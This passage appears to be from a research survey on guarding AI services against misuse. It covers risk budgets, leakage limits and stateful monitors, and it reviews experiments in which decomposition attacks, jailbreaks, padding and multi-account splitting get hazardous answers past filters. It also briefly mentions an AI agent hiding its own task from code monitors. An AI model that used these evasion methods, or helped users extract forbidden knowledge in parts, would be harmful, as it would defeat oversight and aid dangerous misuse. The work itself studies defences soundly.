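0.001 / 10¹¹ = 10⁻¹⁴.

To confirm this figure by counting harms, the provider would need a long period with none. If requests are independent and each has probability p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n requests is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. The provider would therefore need about 3 × 10¹⁴ requests without harm to be 95 percent confident that the risk is no higher than 10⁻¹⁴, which would take about 3,000 years at 100 billion requests a year.

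More traffic wouldn't shorten the wait. With ten times as many requests, the provider would collect evidence ten times faster, but each request could carry only a tenth of the risk. The wait in years is three divided by the number of harms the provider could tolerate per year. If it could tolerate one harm a year, three years without a harm would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the provider would notice every harm and that neither its model nor its users would change in the meantime.

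Other industries also set risk limits too low to check by counting failures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Confirming from flight records alone that this limit is met would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Aircraft engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts tested separately. This is much harder for misuse, because people trying to get past a guardrail change their behaviour when it blocks them.

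Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies set risk thresholds stating how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. A company might decide, for example, that releasing a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A risk budget could implement such a threshold. The threshold would set B for the whole service, and B would be divided into smaller budgets for each account. In one of their examples, a company accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone obtains a biological weapon with its system's help. If that covered a year of 100 billion requests, each request could add only 10⁻¹⁵ to the risk on average.

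Yet they advise against using a threshold as the only basis for a strict decision rule, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which model abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Companies can then base their decisions primarily on tests of those abilities, which are easier to measure than risk. An automatic budget is the kind of strict rule they warn about, and it needs a risk estimate for every request instead of one for each release. A provider that took their advice could still keep the running total, but would have someone investigate an account with a high total instead of automatically refusing its requests.

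They also worry that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A budget would strengthen that incentive, since a company that halved every estimate could answer twice as many requests before reaching B. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler don't let the AI agents assign risk values for a similar reason, but the values still come from specifications that someone has to write and audit. If the provider does both, it decides how much each of its own sales counts against the budget.

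## Limiting leaked information instead of harm probability

A cumulative risk budget needs a harm probability for every request, which depends partly on what people do after the conversation. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) proposes limiting how much a series of answers raises someone's confidence in knowledge they shouldn't have. The provider then has to decide which knowledge is forbidden and estimate what the person already believed, but it doesn't have to predict whether the person will act on that knowledge.

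### Two kinds of adversary

Most tests of safeguards assume what Glukhov and colleagues call a security adversary, who scores 1 if the model produces any output forbidden for the given input and 0 otherwise. This adversary usually uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. A provider that could recognise every forbidden output could defeat this adversary completely by checking answers one at a time.

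An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, whether or not the model ever states it. Suppose that nobody may tell Maria whether her surprise party is on Saturday or Sunday. One friend tells her that it is on the same day as a certain concert, and another tells her that the concert is on Sunday. A filter that blocks only statements of the party's day would pass both sentences, yet Maria can now work out the day. Similarly, an adversary using decomposition asks the model several questions whose answers each pass the filter, then combines those answers to infer the forbidden one.

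Conversely, a security adversary can succeed even when an inferential adversary gains nothing. For example, a jailbreak may produce alarming text that contains only information the adversary already knew.

### The leakage formula

Let p_before be the adversary's confidence in the forbidden answer before the conversation, and p_after the confidence afterwards. Then

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before).

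Leakage calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Someone with no information about which of four possible answers is right gives each a probability of 0.25. If a series of responses raises their confidence in the right answer to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6, or about 1.15 nats. If the responses had made them completely certain, the leakage would have been about 1.39 nats.

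The logarithm alone is a standard measure of information, but it would count a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply it by p_after, which makes the first rise 0.02 nats and the second 1.98. Like uplift, the formula measures only what the model adds, so someone who goes from 90 percent sure to certain gains 0.11 nats, however dangerous the knowledge is.

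A provider can't find the total leakage by applying the formula to each answer and adding the results. If one answer raises confidence from 0.25 to 0.5 and the next raises it to 0.9, the separate leakages are 0.35 and 0.53 nats. They add up to 0.88, but the formula gives 1.15 for the rise from 0.25 to 0.9. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure the whole series at once. Their guarantee applies to expected leakage, which is averaged over the answers the model might give. Expected leakages can be added, as long as each is calculated given the earlier answers.

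### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter, Llama Guard, flagged as unsafe. The same filter screened everything going into and out of the target model, Llama-3.1-70B, so it would have blocked these questions if asked directly. A small helper model first answered each question on its own, then typically made six requests to the target and answered again. They measured leakage as the change in the helper's confidence.

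The researchers compared decomposition with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that tries to get the target model to answer the forbidden question itself. "Flags" is the average number of times the filters were triggered per attack.

| Helper | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
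| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more information in all four comparisons and triggered fewer flags. The chemistry difference with Mistral could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), but the other three were statistically significant. With the Llama helper, decomposition triggered about one flag in every 33 biology attacks, so a provider watching for repeated flags would have had very little evidence.

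*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, reports a larger test with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, four target models and three helpers. Decomposition again leaked more on average. It remained effective against a target that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and whose biology score had fallen from 82 to 44 percent. The researchers were unable to tune the unlearning, however, and a better-tuned version might have leaked less.

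All these models date from 2024. The test measured a small model's confidence in multiple-choice answers, which is very different from the ability to do harm. The 2025 version also notes that domain experts didn't consider the questions and answers explicitly dangerous. Because the baseline was the helper's own first guess, the results don't show how much it could have learned from a textbook. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can pass answers that together reveal what it would have blocked, but it tells us little about how dangerous such leaks are.

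### Information censorship

Glukhov and colleagues call their guarantee (k, ε)-information censorship. A guardrail meets it for a forbidden question if the expected leakage from any k requests is at most ε for every adversary in a stated class. The class specifies which prior beliefs the adversary might have.

Checking every combination of k requests is impractical, so they derive a bound from single answers. If each answer by itself leaks at most ε, then

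leakage from k answers ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how much the answers depend on one another once the forbidden answer is known. If D is zero, ten answers that each leak at most 0.01 nats leak at most 0.1 nats together.

Maria's party shows why D matters. Suppose she thinks either day equally likely for the party and, independently, for the concert. Neither sentence alone changes her confidence in Sunday, so ε and kε are both zero. Together they raise it from 0.5 to 1, a leakage of 0.69 nats, all of it in D. Glukhov and colleagues say that D is zero if, for example, all the model's answers follow from a single true value. But the date of the concert doesn't follow from the date of the party, and the parts of a harmful plan often won't follow from one another either. So D may be large in the cases that motivated the theorem, and calculating it means examining the answers together, which the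 theorem was meant to make unnecessary. The theorem also fixes the k requests in advance, whereas a real adversary can choose each one after reading the last answer.

To show that a guardrail can limit the leakage from a single answer, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The guardrail gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing, where

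t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single answer),

or 1 if that is smaller. If the largest leakage is 1.15 nats and ε is 0.1, t is about 0.087. Users then get a real answer to about one request in 12, and the benefit to honest users falls in the same proportion.

This limits the leakage only on average. About one adversary in 12 gets the whole answer on the first try, and the other 11 get nothing. Someone who repeated the request ten times would have a 60 percent chance of success, even though the expected leakage would be about 0.69 nats, within the permitted kε of 1 nat.

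A cleverer mechanism might withhold less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for any mechanism that keeps each answer's leakage within ε. An honest user can learn at most

ε + H + L

from an answer. H is the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer, and L is how much the answer raises the adversary's confidence in harmless conclusions. The limit uses the smallest value of H + L across all the forbidden questions and all the adversaries in the class, so forbidding more questions can only tighten it.

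For a question about the weather, H is large and the limit hardly matters. But a toxicologist may want the same fact as a poisoner, in which case H is zero. If L is also zero, the toxicologist can learn at most ε. With ε at 0.1 nats, that is about 7 percent of the information needed to identify the correct answer among four equally likely ones.

### The privacy budget

The idea of a leakage limit comes from differential privacy, which protects individuals in a database while releasing statistics about the whole group. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The operator usually achieves this by adding random noise to the answers.

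*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) studies how the privacy guarantee weakens as queries accumulate, even though each query meets it. By the basic composition rule, k queries that are each ε-private are kε-private together. If ε is 0.1, one query can change a probability by a factor of about 1.11, and 20 queries by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Researchers therefore speak of a privacy "budget", which *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes as something to stretch over as many useful answers as possible.

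A more advanced rule lets the total grow with the square root of k if the operator accepts a small allowance δ for failure. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) gives the total as ε√(8k ln(1/δ)) for small ε. For 10,000 queries with ε at 0.01 and δ at one in a million, the total is about 10.5 instead of 100. But the operator must fix k and ε in advance. *PSI (Ψ)* (2016), which describes a system for sharing private data, uses the basic rule across batches of queries because it remains valid when analysts decide how much of the budget to use after seeing earlier results. In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues built running limits that match the advanced rule even when analysts adapt their budget use in this way.

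Differential privacy has two advantages over information censorship. First, *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) notes that differential privacy limits how much an observation can change an adversary's beliefs, regardless of what the adversary already knew. Second, its honest users want different information from what it protects. A medical researcher wants to know how a disease spreads, not whether one particular patient has it, and a count of 412 cases is nearly as useful as the true count of 410. The toxicologist, however, wants the protected fact itself, and a slightly wrong dose is useless to her.

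### When a refusal gives the answer away

Database operators have also protected people by refusing queries. In query auditing, the operator checks whether an answer would disclose too much before giving it. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) describes a common rule, under which the operator refuses a query if its answer, combined with earlier ones, would isolate too small a group of records. The main weaknesses, which a history-aware guardrail shares, are the work of tracking earlier queries and the possibility that several users will collude to get around the limit.

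The auditor's refusals can also leak information. Suppose a database has already revealed that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol is $90,000, and someone now asks for the highest salary between Ann and Bob. If one of them earns $90,000, the answer adds nothing to what the user knows about Carol. If neither does, the answer would reveal that Carol earns $90,000, so the auditor refuses. But anyone who knows the auditor's rule can infer Carol's salary from the refusal.

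*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a simulatable auditor as a remedy. An auditor is simulatable if someone who knows only the queries and the earlier answers could reproduce its decision (UT Austin lecture slides). Such an auditor refuses the question about Ann and Bob whatever they earn, so its refusals reveal nothing, but it also has to refuse some questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

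An output filter isn't simulatable, because it reads the draft answer before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal can reveal something about the draft. Randomised response avoids this if the guardrail returns nothing purely by chance. A provider would want to use it only on suspicious requests, since otherwise people asking harmless questions would lose most of their answers too. The decision to use it would then have to depend only on the request and the record, not on the draft.

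Deliberate avoidance can also leak information. Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five frontier models a secret word and tested whether they could keep it out of their writing. None of them wrote the word, but all five leaked it through topic, imagery and setting, at rates of up to 79 percent. When Holtzman told them to hide the word, they avoided related themes so strongly that the avoidance was detectable. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. A standard refusal message also leaks nothing, as long as the decision to send it doesn't depend on the secret.

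### Counting the possible answers

A cruder bound needs no assumptions about anyone's beliefs. If a guardrail allows only strings from a list of m, including a refusal, each answer carries at most log₂ m bits, and k answers carry at most k log₂ m. With 16 strings, ten answers carry at most 40 bits, because they can form only 16¹⁰ different sequences. This holds even if the answers depend on each other and the user chooses each request after reading the previous answer. Maria needed only one bit, and her two friends could have told her at most two, because each chose between two possible statements.

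The count also limits the user's chance of guessing the secret. If the user's best initial guess has probability p of being right, k answers can raise that to at most p × mᵏ. For a secret with a billion equally likely values, ten yes-or-no answers give the user at most about a one in a million chance of guessing it.

The bound does little to protect a secret with only four possible values, because a single answer chosen from four strings can reveal it. It is also very loose for free text. A 100-word answer in which each word could be any of 50,000 could carry about 1,560 bits. Counting possible answers therefore works much better for a system that picks from a fixed set of replies than for a chatbot.

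Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used attacks on seven models to estimate how much real answers reveal. Attackers who adapted to earlier replies needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer text, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. Hiding the probabilities and reasoning can make an attack take many more queries.

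Their theory is less convincing. They claim that if each query reveals at most I bits, an attacker who accepts an error probability e needs at least log₂(1/e) / I queries. This can't be right for a yes-or-no secret. If the model simply states the secret, the answer carries one bit and a single query is enough, but with e at 1 percent the formula requires seven. Their separate bound for long secrets is sounder. With K equally likely possibilities, the attacker needs at least

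((1 − e) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries, which is 89 if K is 2¹⁰⁰, e is 10 percent and I is one bit. Even then, I must limit what each answer reveals after any earlier answers, as log₂ m does. Kaneko and Baldwin also estimate I from below, so a provider that relied on their estimates could overstate how many queries an attacker needs.

### What the provider has to know

Information censorship protects only the forbidden questions on the provider's list. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) shows that a censor can protect a secret however many queries a user asks, provided that administrators state what is secret and the rules connecting the facts are known. A company could write such rules for its personnel records, but nobody has a complete set of rules linking ordinary chemistry to every dangerous use of it. The list could also become a target for theft.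 *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) warns that its approach requires a central file of all the secrets, which in this case would contain dangerous questions and their answers.

Private documents are easier to protect because their owner knows what they contain. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a small local model reads such documents and gets help from a larger model in the cloud. A ledger records how much each answer could reveal to the cloud. The median answer could reveal 10 nats, and a limit of 16 nats preserved most of the benefit on a question-answering test. On school mathematics problems, however, every answer exceeded 16 nats, so the limit removed the benefit. The limit was also too loose to protect a random six-digit code, which contains only 13.8 nats. Even when the owner knows what needs protecting, then, a limit loose enough to be useful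 may protect very little.

The provider must also know what the adversary already believes. If Maria already knows that the concert is on Sunday, the first friend's sentence leaks 0.69 nats instead of none. A cautious provider would include many kinds of prior knowledge in the class, but the class would then include people who lack only one piece of a plan, and almost any answer could supply that piece. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) says that a precise analysis of an adversary's gain from a database "looks hopeless" if the prior information can be arbitrarily complex.

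Even a known prior can be a poor baseline. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) objects to definitions in which the adversary's belief both guides the adversary's actions and is the baseline for measuring success. The objection applies to Glukhov and colleagues' formula. Suppose one person has no idea which of four answers is right, and another is almost sure of a wrong answer, giving the right one a probability of 0.01. If both end up 90 percent sure of the right answer, the formula gives 1.15 nats for the first person and 4.05 for the second, although they are now equally dangerous.

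Finally, k has to be limited. In *PlanTwin* (2026), which limits what an AI agent discloses about each private item to a cloud model, 58 tasks in one session used up the items' disclosure budgets. The average quality of the agent's plans barely fell, from 0.773 to 0.767, but on coding tasks, which kept returning to the same items, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520. Requests to a public chatbot are harder to count, because people can open new accounts or pool their answers. Some of an attacker's preparation may not be counted at all. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), the adversary learns how a shared public model leaks before choosing a victim.

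The guarantee quickly becomes restrictive as it covers more requests. Under the simple kε rule, keeping the total leakage from 1,000 requests to 0.1 nats means each can leak only 0.0001 nats. If the worst single answer leaks 1.15 nats, randomised response would give a real answer to about one request in 11,500.

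## How well monitors that remember earlier requests perform

Risk budgets and leakage limits restrict what users can get without assessing whether they are honest. A stateful monitor uses each request as evidence about the user and intervenes when the evidence is strong enough. In theory, such a monitor can limit the share of honest users it ever flags. The monitors researchers have tested so far lack that guarantee, so their error rates are known only from experiments.

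### Multiplying the evidence

A monitor can use a likelihood ratio to measure the evidence that a user is malicious. For each request, the ratio is the probability that a malicious user would send it after the earlier requests, divided by the probability that a harmless user would. The monitor starts each account at 1, multiplies by the ratio for each new request, and flags the account if the product reaches a limit.

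Suppose a malicious user has a 50 percent chance of asking a certain question next, and a harmless user has a 5 percent chance. If the user asks it, the monitor multiplies the account's product by 10. If the user asks anything else, it multiplies by 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. For a harmless user, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526 ≈ 1.

A harmless user's product can climb for a while, but it doesn't rise on average, so the share-price argument behind Proposition 4.5 also applies here. The general form of that argument is Ville's inequality: if a quantity that can't be negative starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches L is at most 1/L. With the limit at 10,000, the monitor has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever flagging a given harmless user, however many requests they send. By contrast, a monitor that judged each request separately, with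 an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of error each time, would have a 63 percent chance of flagging a harmless user who sent 10,000 requests.

The guarantee requires accurate probabilities only for harmless users. If the probabilities for malicious users are wrong, the monitor may miss them, but it won't flag more harmless users than the inequality allows. This suits a provider, which has plenty of harmless traffic to study and few known attacks. But the guarantee holds only on average across harmless users. A chemistry teacher who asks the question 20 percent of the time has an average multiplier of about 2.4, so she is much more likely than most people to reach the limit.

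Likelihood ratios also show that padding shouldn't help an attacker evade a good monitor. If the attacker adds requests that honest users send just as often, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the product doesn't change and the earlier evidence still counts. Several of the monitors described below handle padding less well.

### One malicious account in a million

If attackers are rare, even a limit of 10,000 produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one account in a million is malicious and the monitor always catches it. The provider could still flag up to about 100 harmless accounts for each malicious one. Raising the limit to a million would reduce that to about one, but the monitor would catch attackers later. If each of an attacker's requests multiplies the product by ten, the monitor would flag the attacker at the sixth request instead of the fourth, too late to stop a plan that needs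 five answers.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A monitor with a high AUC can still be unusable for any provider. If 5 percent of harmless conversations score higher than every attack and the rest score lower than every attack, the AUC is 0.95, but the monitor can't catch any attacks without also flagging that 5 percent.

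Recall, the share of attacks that a monitor catches, is more informative when measured at a false-positive rate that a provider could accept. Many tests use 10 percent. If a monitor catches 95 percent of attacks at that rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, about as much evidence as a single request in the five-request example. If one account in a million is malicious, a flagged account still has only about a one in 105,000 chance of being malicious. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million, which is too low to measure with a few thousand harmless conversations.

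### How much gets through in parts

Several tests show how much safeguards miss when they have no record of earlier requests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. A language model divided each task into three to nine parts, about six on average. The researchers gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then in parts, and cleared the conversation history between parts.

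| Agents | Result | Whole task | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Refused | 88–96% | 5.5–16.6% |
| The same six | Fully completed | At most 2.8% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Fully completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Filters that checked each part alone did little better. Three guard models (language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe) labelled about 97 percent of the parts harmless. If the other 3 percent were spread randomly across the tasks, a filter would flag at least one part in about one task in six.

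Agents that failed to complete a divided task usually failed because they couldn't operate the software. Refusals accounted for at most a third of these failures. More capable agents might therefore complete more of the tasks. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. A weak model without safety training refused none of the undivided tasks but completed none of them either, so an attacker couldn't have used that model instead. The researchers designed the tasks to be divisible, though, and many harmful goals may be harder to divide.

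DecompBench compares whole tasks with parts sent in separate conversations, so it doesn't separate the effect of dividing a task from the effect of removing the conversation history. Isak and Dressman (2026) measured the two separately in *Magnet*. They gave nine models the parts of a goal, either a kit for stealing passwords or a petrol bomb, in a single message, over several messages in one conversation, or in separate conversations. They ran each combination 20 times, for 1,080 attempts in all, and used a language model to grade how much of the goal each attempt achieved. The average success rate was 18.7 percent in a single message, 26 percent over several messages and 37.4 percent in separate conversations. The increase from 26 to 37.4 percent is the effect of removing the history. That effect varied a good deal between models, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, dividing the goal made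 no meaningful difference.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* compares decomposition with other attacks. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 biology questions and kept 50 that met three conditions: strong models without safeguards agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused to answer, and weak models usually got the answer wrong. Each attack could make 12 calls to the strong model per question. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the questions correctly. One of the four jailbreaks made no difference, and the other three raised the score to between 13 and 19 percent. Two versions of decomposition raised it to 45 and 51 percent.

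GPT-5 scored 1.3 percent, well below what guessing would achieve on these multiple-choice questions, because it refused nearly all of them. The attacker's weak model scored near chance, so the uplift was smaller than the gap between GPT-5's two scores suggests. Decomposition also had less of an advantage against models that refused less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65 percent of the questions directly, and the best jailbreaks, at 89 percent, outperformed decomposition, at 82 percent. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern fits the newer DecompBench results, in which the agents that refused most whole tasks refused few of the parts.

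### Remembering one user's requests

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect the attacker. To make this difficult, they produced the harmful requests by dividing biology questions that models refuse, and the harmless ones by dividing biology questions that models answer. A monitor therefore couldn't distinguish them by subject alone.

Their stateful monitor scores each request separately, keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, and gives them to a language model that judges the user. The researchers tested it on histories of 10 to 400 requests.

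| Detector | What it judges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar attacks | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar attacks | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

These detectors date from 2024, so their absolute scores are also outdated. The gains from seeing earlier requests are more informative. The larger model gained far more than the smaller one, which suggests that a record is most useful to a model that can work out how the requests fit together, although two models are too few to be sure.

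Attackers can also surround the harmful requests with unrelated ones. If a monitor reads only a user's latest requests, up to about a hundred, it no longer sees the harmful ones once enough others have followed. Keeping the most suspicious requests avoids this, but Brown and colleagues found that heavy padding still substantially raised the false-positive rate of every classifier they tried. Which requests are kept also depends on the single-request scores, the weakest part of the system, so a well-disguised part of a harmful task may never be among the 30 kept.

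Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied the same problem in 2025 with sequential monitors, which reread the conversation after each new message and judge what the tasks add up to. Pramod and colleagues reuse the part of Chen's dataset, DecomposedHarm, that concerns agents, and report that it has 582 harmful series of requests and 583 harmless ones. The harmful series have three to 13 requests, with a median of seven, and people checked how each goal had been divided. Chen and colleagues found that placing random harmless requests between the harmful ones made the goal harder for the monitors to recognise, even though the harmful requests were all still in the conversation.

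In a related experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), an AI agent spread a hidden task of its own across several changes to a program. Showing the monitors more history didn't help. Only a monitor that kept track of suspicious signs as they built up across the changes caught the agent.

Isak and Dressman therefore propose recording what a user has obtained instead of scoring how harmful the user seems. Their system, Magnet, starts from a list of components that experts have identified for each kind of attack, such as a web form that collects passwords. After each session, it marks the components the user obtained. Marks are permanent, and the system flags the account once the user has obtained a set fraction of the components for any one attack. Harmless sessions and repeated requests add no marks, so padding can't push earlier evidence out of the record.

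Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One of the others compressed a user's history into a summary, and it became less accurate when harmless sessions diluted the attack or an attacker filled the history with duplicates. Magnet's permanent record avoids this problem but creates another, which risk budgets share. Someone who trains office staff to recognise fraudulent emails may collect marks for most of the components of a fraud over several years of honest work, and nothing they do later will remove those marks. Magnet also can't recognise an attack that the experts didn't list. The researchers assumed that the attacker would use one account and not adapt to the monitor.

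### Attacks missing from the training data

Developers can train a monitor on examples instead of relying on experts to list components. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) use the term "Conversational Risk Accumulation" for danger that builds up over a conversation. They generated pairs of conversations on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, with eight user messages in each conversation. The first set had 1,200 conversations and three types of attack, including decomposition, which they call fragmentation.

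Their monitor tracks how far a conversation has drifted from its original purpose, how much the model has disclosed about people and other subjects, and whether it is refusing less often. A weighted sum of these signals had an AUC of only 0.60, while a small neural network that combined them with other features reached 0.993. The network's AUC fell to 0.83 when the researchers had a language model reword the templates behind the conversations, because much of its success had come from recognising the original wording. They then trained a version that was less able to rely on clues specific to one type of attack, which scored 0.919 on both the original and the reworded conversations.

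That result doesn't extend to types of attack missing from the training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained the network without fragmentation attacks, its AUC on those attacks was 0.45. On the reworded conversations it was 0.16, so the network usually gave the harmless conversation the higher score. Training on four other types instead of two raised this to 0.34, still worse than chance. The revised version did no better, at 0.17 and 0.26. A monitor like this could do worse than chance against a new kind of attack, even if it scores very well on familiar ones.

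The monitor's threshold is also a problem. Mishra and colleagues first set the revised version's threshold at 0.476, to catch 90 percent of attacks. At that level it flagged every ordinary chat they tried. They then used 1,000 ordinary chats to set the threshold at 0.492, which flagged none of them, and reported that the monitor still caught every attack. They recommend this setting for production.

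This is hard to accept for two reasons. Raising a threshold can't catch more attacks, so the two catch rates can't both come from the same scores on the same test. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same chats they used to count false positives, which partly guaranteed that they would find none. Even zero false positives in 1,000 new chats would be compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 flags in a million harmless chats.

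The original network had an AUC of 0.919 on a set of 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. But with the threshold it had learned from synthetic conversations, it caught only 21 percent of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent. It still usually ranked attacks above ordinary chats, but the scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer suited them. The attacks and the chats also came from different collections, so a monitor may have learned to tell the collections apart.

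General-purpose guard models that read the whole conversation did better on the synthetic attacks, without any training on them. On the human-written set, Llama Guard 3 1B's score fell from 0.996 to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. A provider could hardly have predicted this difference from the synthetic test.

### Catching an attack at the right moment

A monitor can stop an attack only if it flags it before the harm is done, and neither AUC nor recall measures that timing. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark to test it, using about 6,200 conversations between users and AI agents. The benchmark covers decomposition and prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a document or website. For each harmful conversation, they marked a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall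 goal. In decomposition attacks, the median window is ten messages long. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

They tested 17 monitor configurations. The results below are for decomposition, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. They measured both recall and timing at a false-positive rate of up to 10 percent.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
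|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious passages and then scores them | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation reduced the share of missed attacks from 22 percent to between 4 and 7 percent. The monitor that saw only one message still did far better than the single-request detectors in the biology test. One likely reason is that the agent it judged had read the whole conversation, so the agent's latest message could reflect earlier requests. The agent's context wouldn't help if the attacker used a new conversation for each part of the attack.

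The timing results are worse, but almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often in response to preparatory steps. If the aim is to stop an attack, an early flag on a real attacker succeeds, but the provider would be interrupting someone whose agent had not yet done anything harmful and might struggle to justify it. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of the five monitors examined by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the researchers chose the thresholds in the table using the test conversations themselves. With thresholds set on separate conversations, Gemma's timing scores for decomposition fell by about 12 points on average.

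Judging the agent's action instead of the user's tasks also made the monitor work against more kinds of attack. The two monitors that read the whole conversation ranked decomposition attacks almost equally well. On prompt injection, the one that judged the latest action reached an AUC of 0.985, while the one that judged the tasks scored 0.52, barely better than chance. A provider that chose between them by decomposition score alone would have picked the wrong one for an agent that reads emails.

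Monitors also raised false alarms when the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of the harmful conversations so that the agent refused. When it refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the copies with most of the models tested. These flags are mistakes if the monitor's job is to stop harmful actions, because the agent took none. A monitor that watches accounts might reasonably count the request as evidence anyway, since a person who is refused may try again in another form.

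The benchmark has limits. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and language models also marked where the harm began in the decomposition attacks. When two different models marked the same 40 conversations, they chose the same message only 67.5 percent of the time. The benchmark has 583 harmless decompositions, so a single false alarm is a rate of about 0.2 percent, and the benchmark can't show how a monitor would perform at the much lower false-alarm rates that a large service needs.

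### Patterns across accounts

An attacker who uses several accounts splits up the record that all these monitors depend on. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares requests across all accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from any account. If a request looks suspicious enough, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99 percent of requests skip this last step and have almost no delay.

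The researchers tested the new monitor on difficult cybersecurity exercises. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several copies of GPT-5.2 that each received only part of the job. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40 percent with their help. An ordinary monitor caught nearly all the attacks within a single conversation, but only about 20 percent of those spread across accounts. The new monitor detected the distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier, measured by the number of steps the attacker had taken.

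The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar wording across accounts. Some of the researchers, who knew fully how the system worked, spent two months trying to defeat it, and the others used their findings to improve it. It is one of the few monitors covered here that have been tested against determined opponents.

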